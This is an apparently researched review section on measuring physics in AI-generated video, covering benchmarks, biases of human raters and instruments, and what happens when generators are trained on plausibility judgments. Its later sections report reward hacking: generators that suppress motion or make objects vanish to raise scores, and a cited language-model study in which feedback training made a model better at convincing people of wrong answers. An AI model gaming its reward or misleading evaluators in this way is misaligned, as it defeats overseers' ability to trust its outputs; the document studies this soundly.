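In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) tested video generators on simulated clips instead of the generators' own output. The matched clips differed only in whether the physics was correct, such as a normal bounce and one that gained energy. The researchers added the same noise to both and measured how accurately the generator predicted it. A smaller error roughly means that the generator assigns the clip a higher likelihood.

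The final score is an error rate, the share of pairs in which the generator assigns the impossible clip at least as high a likelihood as the correct one. Guessing would give 50%. Across 12 generators and 12 scenarios, the best average was 43.6%, from Hunyuan, and the worst was 60.8%. Error rates also differed widely between scenarios. Wan 2.1 14B, for example, had an error rate of 13% for pendulums but 64% for flowing rivers. Fluids had the highest average error of the four areas of physics tested.

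A high error rate does not necessarily mean the generator has learned the wrong physics. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible events may be easier to predict just because they look simpler. The method also requires access to the generator's internal calculations, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial systems.

### Where measurements fail

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) treats gravity as unmeasurable if the tracked ball disappears, jumps or turns into something else. This is sensible, but removing a bad generator's worst clips can make it look better than it is. In the experiment by Arriaga Santana and colleagues, Cosmos-Predict-2.5 never released the object in 48 attempts, so it received no gravity estimate. The alternative is to keep the jumps in the data, as *GAUGE* (2026) does, but then a tracking error can be mistaken for an error in the video's physics.

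Manual checks can also be one-sided. Thozhiyoor and colleagues inspected measured accelerations above 50 metres per second squared and removed those caused by tracking failures. They describe no similar check for very slow falls, so the averages could have been too low if the tracker registered some impacts late.

Small timing errors have a large effect on measurements of short events. At 24 frames per second, a fall of 0.20 seconds takes about five frames. Correct gravity of 9.8 m/s² is measured as 6.7 m/s² if the impact appears one frame late, and as 15.7 m/s² if it appears one frame early.

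Unknown scale also adds uncertainty. *PVBench* (2026) estimates distances with a depth model and assumes 24 frames per second. If a clip plays at 30, every calculated acceleration is 36% too low. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) avoids the problem by checking only whether a falling object's acceleration across the image is constant, so a ball falling under Moon gravity passes.

Many events have no simple equation to check a video against. A splash has no single centre to follow, and *WorldBench* could measure viscosity only because a solid ball was sinking through the liquid. People may judge such events better than instruments do, at least when the faults are obvious, such as a liquid that behaves like a solid.

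### Checking instruments against people

Several of these instruments still depend on human judgment for validation. *RoboProbe* uses human labels to set its thresholds and measure its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' ranking of generators had a rank correlation of 0.44 with a ranking from human ratings, meaning the two agree on about 72% of pairs of generators. In *WorldBench*, 50 people rated clips for motion quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.85 with a score for how closely objects' positions matched a reference clip. That result supports the position score but does not test the estimates of gravity, friction or viscosity.

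Human labels pose the same problem for instruments as for AI judges. An instrument that detects every slow fall would have an AUROC of about 0.5 against those labels if raters miss the error, and below 0.5 if they prefer slow falls. Adjusting the instrument to match the labels would then make it worse.

Testing a measurement method on videos with known physics is safer. Upadhyay and colleagues ran their method on real drops before using it on generated ones. Li and colleagues ran their tracker on simulated clips, some with deliberate errors, and confirmed that it recovered those errors.

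## Whether training, reference clips and better questions improve raters

Clips with known physics can test both raters and instruments. A developer could measure raters' Youden's J on such clips, change the raters or the procedure, and measure it again. Researchers have rarely done this, and they still usually support a rating procedure by showing that raters agree with one another. Hiring people who know physics seems to help little when they judge by eye.

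### Experts without pencil and paper

Proffitt and colleagues gave their wheel problems to bicycle racers and high-school physics teachers as well as undergraduates. In one problem, people saw pairs of wheels that differed in radius, mass or the distribution of mass, and predicted which would reach the bottom of a ramp first. Only the distribution affects which wheel wins, but the undergraduates generally agreed that it made no difference, and they were unsure about radius and mass.

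Proffitt and Kaiser report that the 20 teachers' immediate intuitions matched the students', although the teachers could solve the problems if they had time and something to write on. In informal tests, university physics professors also answered much like novices when they had to answer quickly and without writing down equations. Riding experience did not help either, since the racers showed little awareness that their own wheels behave like gyroscopes.

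Twenty teachers are too few to rule out a modest advantage, and wheels belong to the class of motion that people judge worst. Physicists might do better with falling objects, but according to *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, even university physics students have shown the common belief that heavier objects fall faster. In an experiment described in the same article, people watched simulated spheres fall about two metres. They accepted impossibly fast falls for a wooden sphere and impossibly slow ones for a polystyrene sphere. It would be useful to know whether physicists do the same.

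A developer who hires physicists should therefore ask them for calculations. Suppose a clip at 24 frames per second shows a ball falling one metre from rest. A physicist can calculate that the fall should take about 11 frames, count 25, and conclude that gravity in the clip is about 1.8 metres per second squared. This takes longer than giving a rating, and it is a measurement rather than a judgment. Physicists can also choose scenes whose outcome can be calculated and write down in advance what should happen.

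The experts in *Physion-Eval* had training and slow-motion playback as well as their degrees, so their results cannot show how much the degrees contributed.

### Explaining the law of balance

Teaching people the relevant law just before they judge has somewhat better support. The evidence comes from Samuel and Kerzel's 2011 experiment, in which the bias towards calling shapes unstable shrank after an explanation of the law. Bahr and colleagues report that people first had three seconds to say whether an irregular shape would fall left, fall right or stay up. The experimenters then explained how to judge balance and had them judge the same shapes again. They received no feedback on accuracy in either round.

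The people who were most biased at first improved most, but Bahr and colleagues do not give the size of the reduction in bias. Some of the reduction could be due to practice, because everyone had already seen the shapes once. The larger improvement among the most biased people is also weak evidence of learning, since extreme first scores are partly due to chance and second scores tend to be closer to average even if nobody has learned anything.

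Other kinds of help did not remove the bias. It appeared in Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco's study even though people first practised with corrective feedback, and in the cube-stacking study even though people saw each stack from three angles.

A different question may work better. Cholewiak, Fleming and Singh (2015), in *Perception of physical stability and center of mass of 3-D objects*, asked people to tilt an object at the edge of a table until it seemed equally likely to fall or to return upright. The objects looked like wooden cones with the tops cut off. Such an object tips over once its centre of mass passes the edge of its base, at an angle $\theta$ given by

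$$\tan\theta = \frac{r}{h},$$

where $r$ is the radius of the base and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. The 13 people whose settings were consistent enough to analyse made fairly small errors on average. They underestimated the stability of short, wide objects and overestimated that of tall, narrow ones, but they had no consistent bias towards calling objects unstable.

The difference could arise because people have more reason to be cautious when asked whether something will fall than when asked to find its balance point. The simpler shapes or the stereoscopic display could also explain it. *Real and visually-induced body inclination differently affect the perception of object stability* suggests that the cautious answers may come from the difficulty of judging stability. If so, any display that makes the judgment easier should help.

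### A controlled rating procedure

Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) combined many of the usual remedies in *PhyGround*. They recruited 459 annotators to rate 2,000 clips that eight generators had made from 250 prompts. The annotators came from selective universities in North America and took part for extra course credit. Thirty-five were graduate students who had taken university physics.

The team first added an expected outcome to any prompt that lacked one. For example, they extended "A ball rolls across a table" so that the ball also reaches the edge, falls off and bounces on the floor. Without this, a generated video could show the ball staying on the table, which would leave raters nothing to judge. The team also removed prompts with more than one correct outcome, such as a javelin throw of unspecified force.

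Before rating, annotators worked through three examples with scores and reasons: a water balloon hitting a cardboard target, a tyre crushing a glass bottle, and a bat hitting a baseball. Each then rated only about 13 clips, to prevent fatigue. They watched the clips on a desktop computer in random order, without knowing which generator had made them.

Annotators gave each clip a score from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt, whether events happened in a plausible order, and whether objects kept their appearance and shape. They also scored between two and four physical laws, depending on the scene. The full list has 13:

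- **Solid bodies:** gravity, inertia, momentum, impenetrability, collision response and material properties.
- **Liquids:** buoyancy, displacement, flow, behaviour at boundaries and continuity.
- **Light:** reflection and shadow.

Lin and colleagues then looked for careless annotators, using four signals.

| Signal | What counted as suspicious |
|---|---|
| Variation in an annotator's scores | The same score throughout, or a standard deviation below 0.3 |
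| Variation within a clip | Identical scores on every question about a clip |
| Difference from other annotators | More than 1.8 points on average for the same clips and questions |
| Behaviour on the site | Typically under 30 seconds on a clip, or never playing any |

Screening removed 107 annotators, or 23%. Annotators who disagreed with others were removed only if they also behaved suspiciously or tended to give identical scores within a clip. This safeguard is sensible because someone who notices a fault that everyone else misses will also disagree with them.

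The filter changed the generators' average scores on the three general questions by about 0.06 points, roughly twice as much as removing a similar number of annotators at random. The filter probably improved the data, since nobody can judge a clip without playing it. But careful annotators who share a mistaken belief would pass all four checks.

### What the questions cover

Scoring the laws separately shows developers differences between generators that a single score hides. The generators Wan2.2-27B and Veo 3.1 tied for first place overall with 3.28 out of 5, but Veo was clearly better with liquids (3.65 against 3.18) and Wan was slightly better with solid bodies (3.23 against 3.12).

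The questions are less suited to detecting errors in speed. Annotators rated how well objects moved "in accordance with gravity", with a note that unsupported objects fall downward, projectiles follow curved paths and poured liquids descend. A ball that falls as slowly as it would on the Moon would still fit this description. The momentum question covers only the directions in which objects move after a collision, and the 13 laws do not include conservation of energy.

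Lin and colleagues wrote a more specific checklist, with questions such as whether any heavy object drifts down unrealistically slowly. They gave it only to AI judges because they thought it would burden human annotators and make their scoring mechanical. The checklist raised the average liquids score of one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 1.86 to 3.29, close to the human average of 3.57 for the same clips. More specific questions can therefore change a judge's answers, but this test measured only agreement with people. Giving the checklist to half of the human annotators, using clips with known physics, would show whether it makes people more accurate.

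The choice of prompts also favours visible errors. Lin and colleagues kept a prompt only if viewers could tell immediately, without expertise or frame-by-frame analysis, whether the expected outcome had occurred. This makes rating easier but excludes many of the cases in which raters most need help.

Across the eight generators, solid bodies received the lowest average score (2.79), followed by liquids (3.08) and light (3.24). Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that rigid motion and collisions are particularly hard to generate. Light could also have scored higher because raters missed more faults in reflections and shadows, as untrained viewers did with optics in *Physion-Eval*.

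### Reliable rankings and correct rankings

Lin and colleagues tested whether their ranking of the generators depended on which annotators took part. They randomly split the remaining 352 annotators in half 100 times, ranking the generators separately with each half. The average rank correlation between the halves was 0.93 for the overall score and 0.91 for the physics score. Individual annotators agreed much less, on 73% of the pairwise comparisons derived from their total scores.

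The high correlation shows that the ranking is *reliable*, meaning that another group of similar annotators would produce nearly the same one. It does not show that the ranking is *valid*, meaning that the generators with better physics come out on top. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose a panel's average score for generator $m$ is

$$S_m = q_m + b_m + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $q_m$ is how correct the generator's physics is, $b_m$ is the error that all raters share, and $\varepsilon_m$ is random error. Both halves of the panel have the same $q_m$ and $b_m$. Adding raters shrinks only $\varepsilon_m$, so the halves agree more and more closely even if the shared error is large.

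If the shared error varies across generators as much as the quality of their physics does, and the two are unrelated, the scores of an infinitely large panel would correlate at only 0.71 with correct physics. The result could be worse if raters like slow falls so much that they give the highest gravity scores to the generators with the slowest falls. The scores from the two halves of the panel would then have a correlation near 1 with each other, but both halves would rank the generators in the wrong order.

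Lin and colleagues' results are good evidence for using many raters. When they kept only 20 randomly chosen annotators, the generators' scores on the general questions typically shifted by 0.20 points, compared with 0.03 when they dropped 30% of the full panel. Checking whether the ratings are accurate would require an outside reference, such as clips of falls at known speeds mixed in among the generated ones.

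Their measure of difficulty has the same limitation. They classified about 30% of clips as very hard because annotators disagreed about them. Annotators also spent the most time on these clips, which suggests they made an effort. But if all the annotators miss an error, their agreement could make the clip count as easy.

The 35 graduate students probably could not solve this problem either. Lin and colleagues considered 30 seconds a realistic minimum for watching a clip and answering five to seven questions. At that pace, a physicist has little time to calculate and must rely on the kind of quick intuition that failed the physics teachers. The published scores average the experts' ratings with everyone else's.

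### Showing the correct clip first

Raters do not need to know how an event should unfold if they can see a correct version of it. In *PhysInOne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of simulated scenes, each with a video of the motion the simulator calculated. They gave video generators the opening images, and usually the scene descriptions, and had 34 people rank 801 of the resulting clips.

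Raters watched the simulated reference video before any generated ones. They then ranked the generated clips for that scene, without ties and without knowing which model made each one. The first criterion was how closely moving objects followed the reference in timing, direction, acceleration and interaction. The others covered whether the motion fitted the prompt, whether it was smooth, and whether objects kept their shape and identity and did not disappear.

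Under the first criterion, raters judge whether a clip matches a reference instead of whether it looks plausible. A rater who believes that heavy balls fall faster can still see that the generated ball lands later than the reference ball. This change matters most when viewers find an error more natural than correct motion. In the bouncing-ball experiment that Vicovaro and colleagues describe, some viewers could tell growing gravity from normal gravity but still found growing gravity more natural. Asking them which clip matches a correct one would use their ability to see the difference and ignore their preference.

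This is a strong argument, but *PhysInOne* did not test it, because it had no comparison group that ranked the clips without the reference. Raters also had to remember the reference while they watched the generated clips, and small differences in timing may be hard to remember. The other five criteria also gave raters reasons to prefer one clip to another.

Zhou and colleagues compared the human rankings with an automatic score that measures how closely a generated clip's patterns of change match those of the reference. They describe the two as highly correlated, but the published averages for ten versions of three generators give a correlation of only about 0.5. With so few versions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9. The original CogVideoX had the third-highest automatic score but came seventh in the human ratings. It is unclear which ranking was closer to the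 physics, because the automatic score also depends on what the images look like.

A reference clip is useful only if the event has one correct continuation. A ball of unknown material could bounce to many heights, and a rater told to match the reference would mark down a physically possible bounce. The generated clip must also start from the same positions and speeds as the reference. Any error in the simulator that produced the reference becomes part of the standard.

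Often no reference clip exists, because a person can ask a video generator for a scene that nobody has filmed or simulated, and a robot's planner predicts the results of many actions that the robot never carries out. Developers can sometimes put a comparison inside the clip instead, as Thozhiyoor and colleagues did with two blocks sliding down matching slopes. Viewers can then check whether the blocks arrive together without knowing how long the slide should take.

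A simulated reference usually comes with the exact position of every object. A computer can then compare the timing more precisely than a person can, if it can track the generated objects. Raters are still useful when tracking fails because an object changes shape or disappears.

### Replay, slow motion and side-by-side viewing

Letting people rewatch a clip does not seem to be enough to correct their judgments. Hecht and Bertamini's students could replay each shallow throw and still preferred a ball that sped up after release. The people who adjusted rolling balls in virtual reality watched the motion many times, and their final settings still depended on their starting settings. Neither experiment included a group without replay, so replay may have helped a little.

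Slow motion should make some errors easier to spot and others harder. A 60-millisecond delay between an impact and the struck ball's movement lasts 240 milliseconds at quarter speed, which should be much easier to see. But slow motion makes gravity look weaker, so a correct fall looks wrong and the rater can no longer use its normal speed as a guide. A cautious procedure would have raters judge falls and throws at normal speed first, then use slow motion to check contacts and changes of shape.

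Side-by-side viewing has the most encouraging results. Motamed and colleagues' students almost always picked the real clip over a generated one, and Gao and colleagues' raters usually preferred re-timed clips to the slow originals. Neither team had people judge the same clips one at a time, so their results don't show how much the pairing helped. A pair of generated clips is less informative than a pair in which one clip is known to be correct. If a ball falls too slowly in both clips, a rater can at best choose the faster fall, and one who prefers slow falls will choose the slower.

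## What happens when models are trained on plausibility judgments

A rater who prefers videos in which objects fall too slowly makes only their own comparisons less accurate. If a developer trains a generator on thousands of choices by people who share that preference, the preference can affect every falling object the generator produces.

### The training loop

Training on plausibility judgments usually takes four steps. People judge a set of generated clips, and developers fit a reward model to their judgments. The generator then makes new clips, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Finally, people judge clips from the trained generator to check that higher scores reflect better clips.

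The third step often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. The developer then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of clip $y$, $\pi$ is the generator in training and $\pi_0$ is the original. The divergence $D$ measures how much their outputs differ, and a large $\lambda$ keeps the generator close to its starting point.

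Many developers skip the final human check or replace it with another automatic score. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) describes a project that included one. The team trained a language model to write code for animations, with an AI judge providing the reward, and compared the judge's verdicts with human ones at each stage. They agreed 100% of the time for the original model, 88.2% after training on examples and 88.7% after training on the reward. Agreement held steady during training on the reward, which suggests that the model had not learned to raise its score through flaws that people could see but the judge missed. The 100% partly reflects the original model's occasional failure to produce a playable video, which is easy to agree on. The check also can't reveal errors that both the judge and the people miss.

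### What two judges can teach

In *WorldModelBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues carried out the first three steps. Each clip received 1.7 votes on average. For every prompt, they trained the judge on clips from 12 generators and on the real video the prompt was drawn from, which they gave full marks without a vote. This is a useful safeguard because the training data then includes some correct motion that no rater could have marked down.

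The team then trained the open generator Open-Sora to raise the sum of all the judge's scores. The human votes show how much each score could contribute.

| Item | Human scores across 14 generators | Open-Sora before training | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction (0 to 3) | 1.33 to 2.36 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| Solids keep their shape | 0.25 to 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| No flicker or choppy motion | 0.25 to 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
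| Quality of single frames | 0.37 to 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Solids do not pass through each other | 0.60 to 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No motion without a force | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Gravity | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Liquids | 0.92 to 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gravity accounts for only 2% of the possible gain, while the first four items account for more than 80%. This fits the resulting example clips, which flickered less and followed the prompt better. The gravity votes also barely separate good generators from bad ones. Kling, which had the highest total score, got 0.93 for gravity, while the image-to-video version of Open-Sora, which had the lowest, got 0.94. A judge that approved the gravity in every clip would agree with the voters on at least nine clips in ten.

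Things could fall too slowly and still get high approval, because the voters judged whether anything defied gravity, for example by floating, and a slow fall would pass that test. Thozhiyoor and colleagues later measured generators and found an average effective gravity of about a fifth of the Earth's.

The judge in *WorldPhy* addresses speed more directly. Chu and colleagues gave four annotators six physical criteria, and the one on support and motion counts falling too quickly or too slowly as a violation. They trained the judge, WorldPhyReward, on most of the annotators' ratings, and it writes a short reason before each verdict. At first it tended to miss subtle violations. Doubling the weight of violations in training raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 73.7% on 1,400 ratings held out of training.

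The judge was least accurate on support and motion, at 65.8%, and most accurate on whether joints and hinges moved properly, at 79.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model without this training, scored higher on support and motion, at 69%. One reason for the judge's lower accuracy there may be that WorldPhyReward samples only about five frames per second. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so the judge receives two or three frames of it, and a fall that takes 20% longer adds about half a frame. Even if the annotators had labelled every slow fall correctly, the judge might not have learned to recognise slow falls from so few frames.

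The judge trained on robot clips predicts which clips people prefer. Annotators compared 50 pairs of robot clips from generators in its training data and 50 pairs from other generators, and its choices matched theirs on 39 of the first set and 38 of the second. The *WorldModelBench* judge matched them on 25 and 26, about half, so a judge trained on general footage may be of little use for robots.

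Chu and colleagues used their judge to score 13 generators. Kling 3.0 came first with 6.60 out of 7, just ahead of MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0. All 13 scored lowest on the same two criteria, which were support and motion, and whether objects moved because of valid contact. Those could be real weaknesses in the generators, but the judge is also relatively inaccurate on both criteria. Chu and colleagues have not yet trained a generator on the judge's scores and describe that as future work.

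### What optimisation does with each kind of error

A simple model shows what training would do with a detected, a missed and a preferred error. Let $x$ be the effective gravity in a generated clip, and suppose that the learned score is highest at some value $b$:

$$r(x) = -\tfrac{k}{2}(x-b)^2$$

The constant $k$ sets how quickly the score drops on either side. Suppose also that the original generator's clips follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Maximising the score minus the penalty gives a new distribution proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$. Multiplying the two exponentials and completing the square shows that this is another bell curve, with mean

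$$\mu = (1-w)\,m + w\,b, \qquad w = \frac{k s^2}{\lambda + k s^2}.$$

As the developer relaxes the penalty, the weight $w$ rises from 0 towards 1 and the generator moves from $m$ towards $b$. The true value of gravity does not appear in the formula. If raters notice both when gravity is too strong and when it is too weak, $b$ is 9.8 and training corrects the generator, but if they prefer a wrong value, training moves the generator towards that value.

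Suppose raters like falls best at a gravity of 7 metres per second squared (an invented figure), and the developer trains a weak generator and a good one.

| Weight on the learned score ($w$) | Weak generator | Good generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The weak generator improves a lot because 7 is much closer to the truth than 2, but the good generator starts almost correct and gets steadily worse. Early success with preference training is therefore not evidence that the same raters will help a better generator later.

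Adding raters does not help. A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the raters' average favourite, but that average is still 7.

For a missed error, the score is flat. Say that raters are equally happy with any gravity between 5 and 15, so $r(x) = 0$ in that range, and that the score falls off outside it with $k = 0.1$. Developers rarely train on physics alone, so suppose the total reward also has a small term for visual quality. If slower objects look slightly sharper, that term might be $-0.01x$. Inside the flat range nothing opposes it, and without a penalty for drifting the generator slides down to the lower edge. It stops just below 5, where the two slopes cancel:

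$$0.1\,(5 - x) = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 4.9.$$

Gravity ends up at half its real strength, so a one-metre fall takes 0.64 seconds instead of 0.45. If faster objects looked slightly sharper, the same calculation would give a gravity of 15.1 m/s², about three times as strong. A term too small for anyone to notice causes this difference. A strong penalty for drifting from the original generator would limit the change, but it would also keep gravity near that generator's value.

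Adding more raters does not change this result either. With a small panel, ratings in the flat range slope by chance, and training follows those slopes as well as the quality term. A large panel removes the chance slopes, so only the quality term guides training in that range.

For most real errors, people probably reject large deviations and accept small ones. Training on their judgments should then improve a very bad generator until its errors are small enough for people to accept, but do little to reduce them further.

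### Scores that rise without better clips

So far we have assumed that the reward model copies the raters' judgments perfectly. Real reward models make errors that the raters would not, and training can exploit those errors. The generator then earns high scores with clips that the raters would not have liked, which is known as *reward hacking*.

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) traces one such fault to the pairwise formula, which trains the reward model to score a good clip above a bad one but not to give equally good clips similar scores. Suppose a failed clip scores 0 and two equally good clips score 2 and 6. Both good clips already score above the failed one, so the formula does little to bring their scores together. A generator trained on these scores will imitate whatever raised the second clip's score to 6, which may be an irrelevant feature such as a certain background.

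Their remedy adds pairs of good clips marked as ties. For a score difference $\Delta$, a tie contributes

$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

to the training loss. This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it rises to 2.02 when they differ by 4. The team trained one reward model with ties and one without, then used each to train the generator HunyuanVideo. The two reward models were almost equally accurate (78.3% and 77.6%), but the generator trained with ties scored 0.33 on an automatic measure of motion quality, against 0.17 for the other. Accuracy on a fixed set of clips is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model behaves once a generator is optimising against it.

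The remedy does not correct errors that raters share. If raters accept a clip in which an object falls too slowly, the team counts the clip as good, and the tie term trains the reward model to give it the same score as a clip of a correct fall.

Lian and colleagues also had five annotators label clips in two ways. The annotators agreed on 77% of labels when they passed or failed single clips on set criteria, and on 55% when they chose between two clips. The option to call a tie lowers chance agreement, but agreement corrected for chance was also higher for single clips (0.49 versus 0.35). Judging single clips is therefore attractive for reducing random error, but not for reducing errors that raters share, because a rater who sees one slow fall has no faster one to compare it with.

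### Generators that learn to move less

The best evidence that a video generator can pick up its raters' biases concerns the amount of motion. Raters tend to approve of clips in which little happens, since fewer things can go wrong. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports that a generator trained directly on people's choices between clips beat the original on every measure except how much things moved, and attributes the exception to a motion bias in the preference data. In one example, the original generator gave a dancer deformed limbs, and the trained version fixed the limbs but left the dancer almost still.

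The team then made pairs of clips with similar motion, so that raters could not favour the calmer one, and collected judgments about short stretches of each clip. Training on these labels gave the same quality with much more movement, and required 10,000 labelled videos instead of 30,000. Changing what raters compare can remove a bias without changing the raters. The same idea could work for physics if both clips in a pair had the same fall time, but the generator would then learn nothing about falling from the raters.

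Some developers try to offset the bias toward slow motion. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes training with six reward models, whose rewards include full marks for realistic speed and a penalty for artificial slow motion. This should help if the model that scores speed judges it accurately. If that model was trained on ratings from people who like slow falls, it would have the same bias.

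### Rewards from an equation of motion

A *measured reward* is a training score computed from tracked motion or a physical equation, without human judgment. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used measured rewards in *What about gravity in video generation?* because they think people and AI judges can't assess physics precisely, except for gross violations. Their method, NewtonRewards, starts from a version of Open-Sora that they had trained on 50,000 simulated clips of objects falling, flying through the air, and sliding up or down ramps.

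Software first estimates how far each part of the image moves from one frame to the next. If an object accelerates steadily, this movement $\phi$ changes by the same amount every frame, so

$$\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} = 0.$$

The reward penalises any departure from zero. An object that moves 2, 4 and then 6 pixels in successive frames satisfies the equation, because $6 - 8 + 2 = 0$. So does one that moves 1, 2 and then 3 pixels under half the acceleration, one that moves a steady 5 pixels per frame, and one that does not move. The reward can penalise a fall whose acceleration changes halfway, but it does not depend on the strength of gravity.

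A second term supplies some of what is missing by comparing the visual features of each generated clip with those of a simulated clip of the same scene. Le and colleagues call this a mass term because they reason that an object's appearance gives some indication of its mass. They measured each term's effect against the generator before this stage.

| Training reward | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
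|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | −12.4% | −5.9% | −8.5% |
| Equation only | −3.9% | −2.0% | −23.8% |
| Comparison with the simulated clip only | +1.0% | No change | +0.2% |

When trained with the equation alone, the model learned the easiest way to satisfy it, which was to reduce velocities to zero and make objects vanish from the scene. The comparison term prevents this because a clip without its object looks very different from the simulated one. Position error also fell slightly with the equation alone, so the collapse probably did not affect every clip.

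This faulty version had the lowest acceleration error of the three, so a developer who looked only at that number would have chosen the generator whose objects disappear. Anyone watching the clips would have seen the problem, since people are good at noticing when a visible object vanishes.

With both terms, acceleration error also fell by 16% on higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than the training clips contained. Another limitation of the equation is that it does not hold at an impact, when velocity changes abruptly. An object dropped from 1.5 metres lands after about nine frames of a 32-frame clip, so the reward penalises a correct landing if the clip shows one.

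### Rewards from a simulated body

*PhyMotion* (2026) applies a measured reward to generated clips of people moving. Software reconstructs the person as a three-dimensional body and transfers the movement to a human model in a physics simulator. The reward is the average of three scores. The first covers faults in the body itself, such as joints that bend too far or a hand that passes through a hip. The second covers contact with the ground, including sliding feet and poor balance. The third covers whether a real body could produce the forces the movement requires.

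The team first checked these scores against human judgments of 1,200 pairs of clips. The scores agreed with the raters' preferences about 80% of the time, while most existing automatic scores agreed 50% to 66%. The team then trained two small generators on the reward. Raters compared clips from one of them, Causal Forcing, with clips from six other models, including the version of Causal Forcing not trained on the reward. They saw 1,487 pairs and judged body structure, balance and how natural the motion looked.

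The trained generator came first with a rating of 1621 on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with 1553 for its untrained version. This 68-point lead means people would prefer the trained version about 60% of the time. The trained version also finished 17 points ahead of Wan 2.2 14B, a model about ten times its size, but that lead is too small to be reliable.

Every other automatic score for this generator also improved, except VBench's Dynamic Degree, which measures how much things move. It fell from 0.63 to 0.41, and from 0.93 to 0.42 for the other generator. When the team instead trained Causal Forcing with a reward model trained on human ratings of motion quality, Dynamic Degree fell only to 0.57, so the measured reward suppressed motion more than the learned one did.

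The reward's definition suggests why, since it deducts points for mechanical effort, calculated from the body's estimated torques and speeds. A person standing still loses no points for effort and stays within every limit on joint speed, torque and force against the ground. The team shows a few clips in which the generator simplified or suppressed a difficult action, and calls this reward hacking.

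Although the generator produced less motion after training, Gemini judged that it fully performed the requested action in 21.5% of clips, up from 13.9% before. Three people also rated the pace of 500 clips. The share that looked too fast or jittery fell from 10% to 4%, so some of the lost motion was unwanted. However, the share that looked too slow rose from 3% to 8%.

The preference test was not a good safeguard against this slowdown, which only a separate question about pace revealed. None of the test's three questions asked whether the person had performed the requested action. The instructions mentioned realistic timing, but only as one of several factors in how natural the motion looked. In the earlier comparison of 1,200 pairs, human ratings had also correlated slightly negatively with Dynamic Degree (−0.135), so raters, like the reward, tended slightly to favor calmer clips. When both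 share this bias, a good result in the preference test can't show that it is harmless.

### Theorems about mistaken evaluators

Research on training from human feedback has studied the same problem, mostly without reference to video. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues published one of the strictest results. They call a substitute reward *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that if a system can adopt any policy, including those that act partly at random, a substitute for a meaningful true reward is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A system learns nothing from a constant reward, so in practice any useful but imperfect reward can be hacked. The theorem establishes that a harmful exploit exists, but training may not find it, and a penalty for drifting may keep the generator away from it.

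The pairwise formula assumes that people choose the better clip except for random errors, which is false if they share a bias. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved in 2022 that a small mistake in the assumed model of a person can, in the worst case, make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward stays in proportion to the mistake. The error is similarly limited in the gravity example above, because raters whose favourite value is off by 2.8 pull the generator off by at most 2.8.

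Developers who know how evaluators go wrong can try to correct for the errors. In 2025, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed modeling what an evaluator believes an AI system did and interpreting the feedback in light of that belief. They worked out when this is enough to recover what the evaluator wants and when some ambiguity remains.

The gravity example shows both cases. Suppose tests on clips with known physics reveal that raters' favourite value differs from the true one by $\delta = b - 9.8 = -2.8$. The developer can then replace the learned score $r(x)$ with

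$$r(x + \delta) = -\tfrac{k}{2}(x + \delta - b)^2 = -\tfrac{k}{2}(x - 9.8)^2,$$

which peaks in the right place. This works for a preferred error because the raters' answers still change with gravity. It fails for a missed error, since shifting a flat score gives another flat score. A developer who knows that raters can't tell 5 from 15 still doesn't know which value a clip should have.

The correction also has to fit the scene. Hecht and Bertamini's viewers preferred early acceleration in shallow throws but not in steep ones, so a correction measured on shallow throws could introduce a new error into steep ones. A developer who can measure the correct value in every scene has little reason to ask raters. Modelling raters' beliefs is most useful if a bias measured in a few testable scenes carries over to scenes that nobody can measure.

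### Experiments, and one that is missing

In the best-known experiment on over-optimised rewards, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the large model's scores for the language model's outputs first rose and then fell. Increasing the size of the smaller reward models or the amount of training data reduced the problem. But the large model was correct by definition, so the experiment measured only the harm from copying an evaluator imperfectly, not the harm from the evaluator's own errors, which more data cannot correct.

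Another language experiment is closer to the case of mistaken raters. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. After this training, people with limited time to check the answers accepted more wrong ones.

No published experiment appears to have shown that preference training makes a video generator reproduce a mistaken human belief about physics. *DenseDPO* comes closest, but a preference for calm clips, unlike an impetus belief, isn't a belief about how things move. Nor has anyone shown that preference training doesn't have this effect. Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured slow falls in generated video, but their measurements don't settle the question because they did not compare generators before and after preference training. Slow falls could come from the training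 footage, which includes slow-motion video, or from the way generators stretch events to fill a clip.

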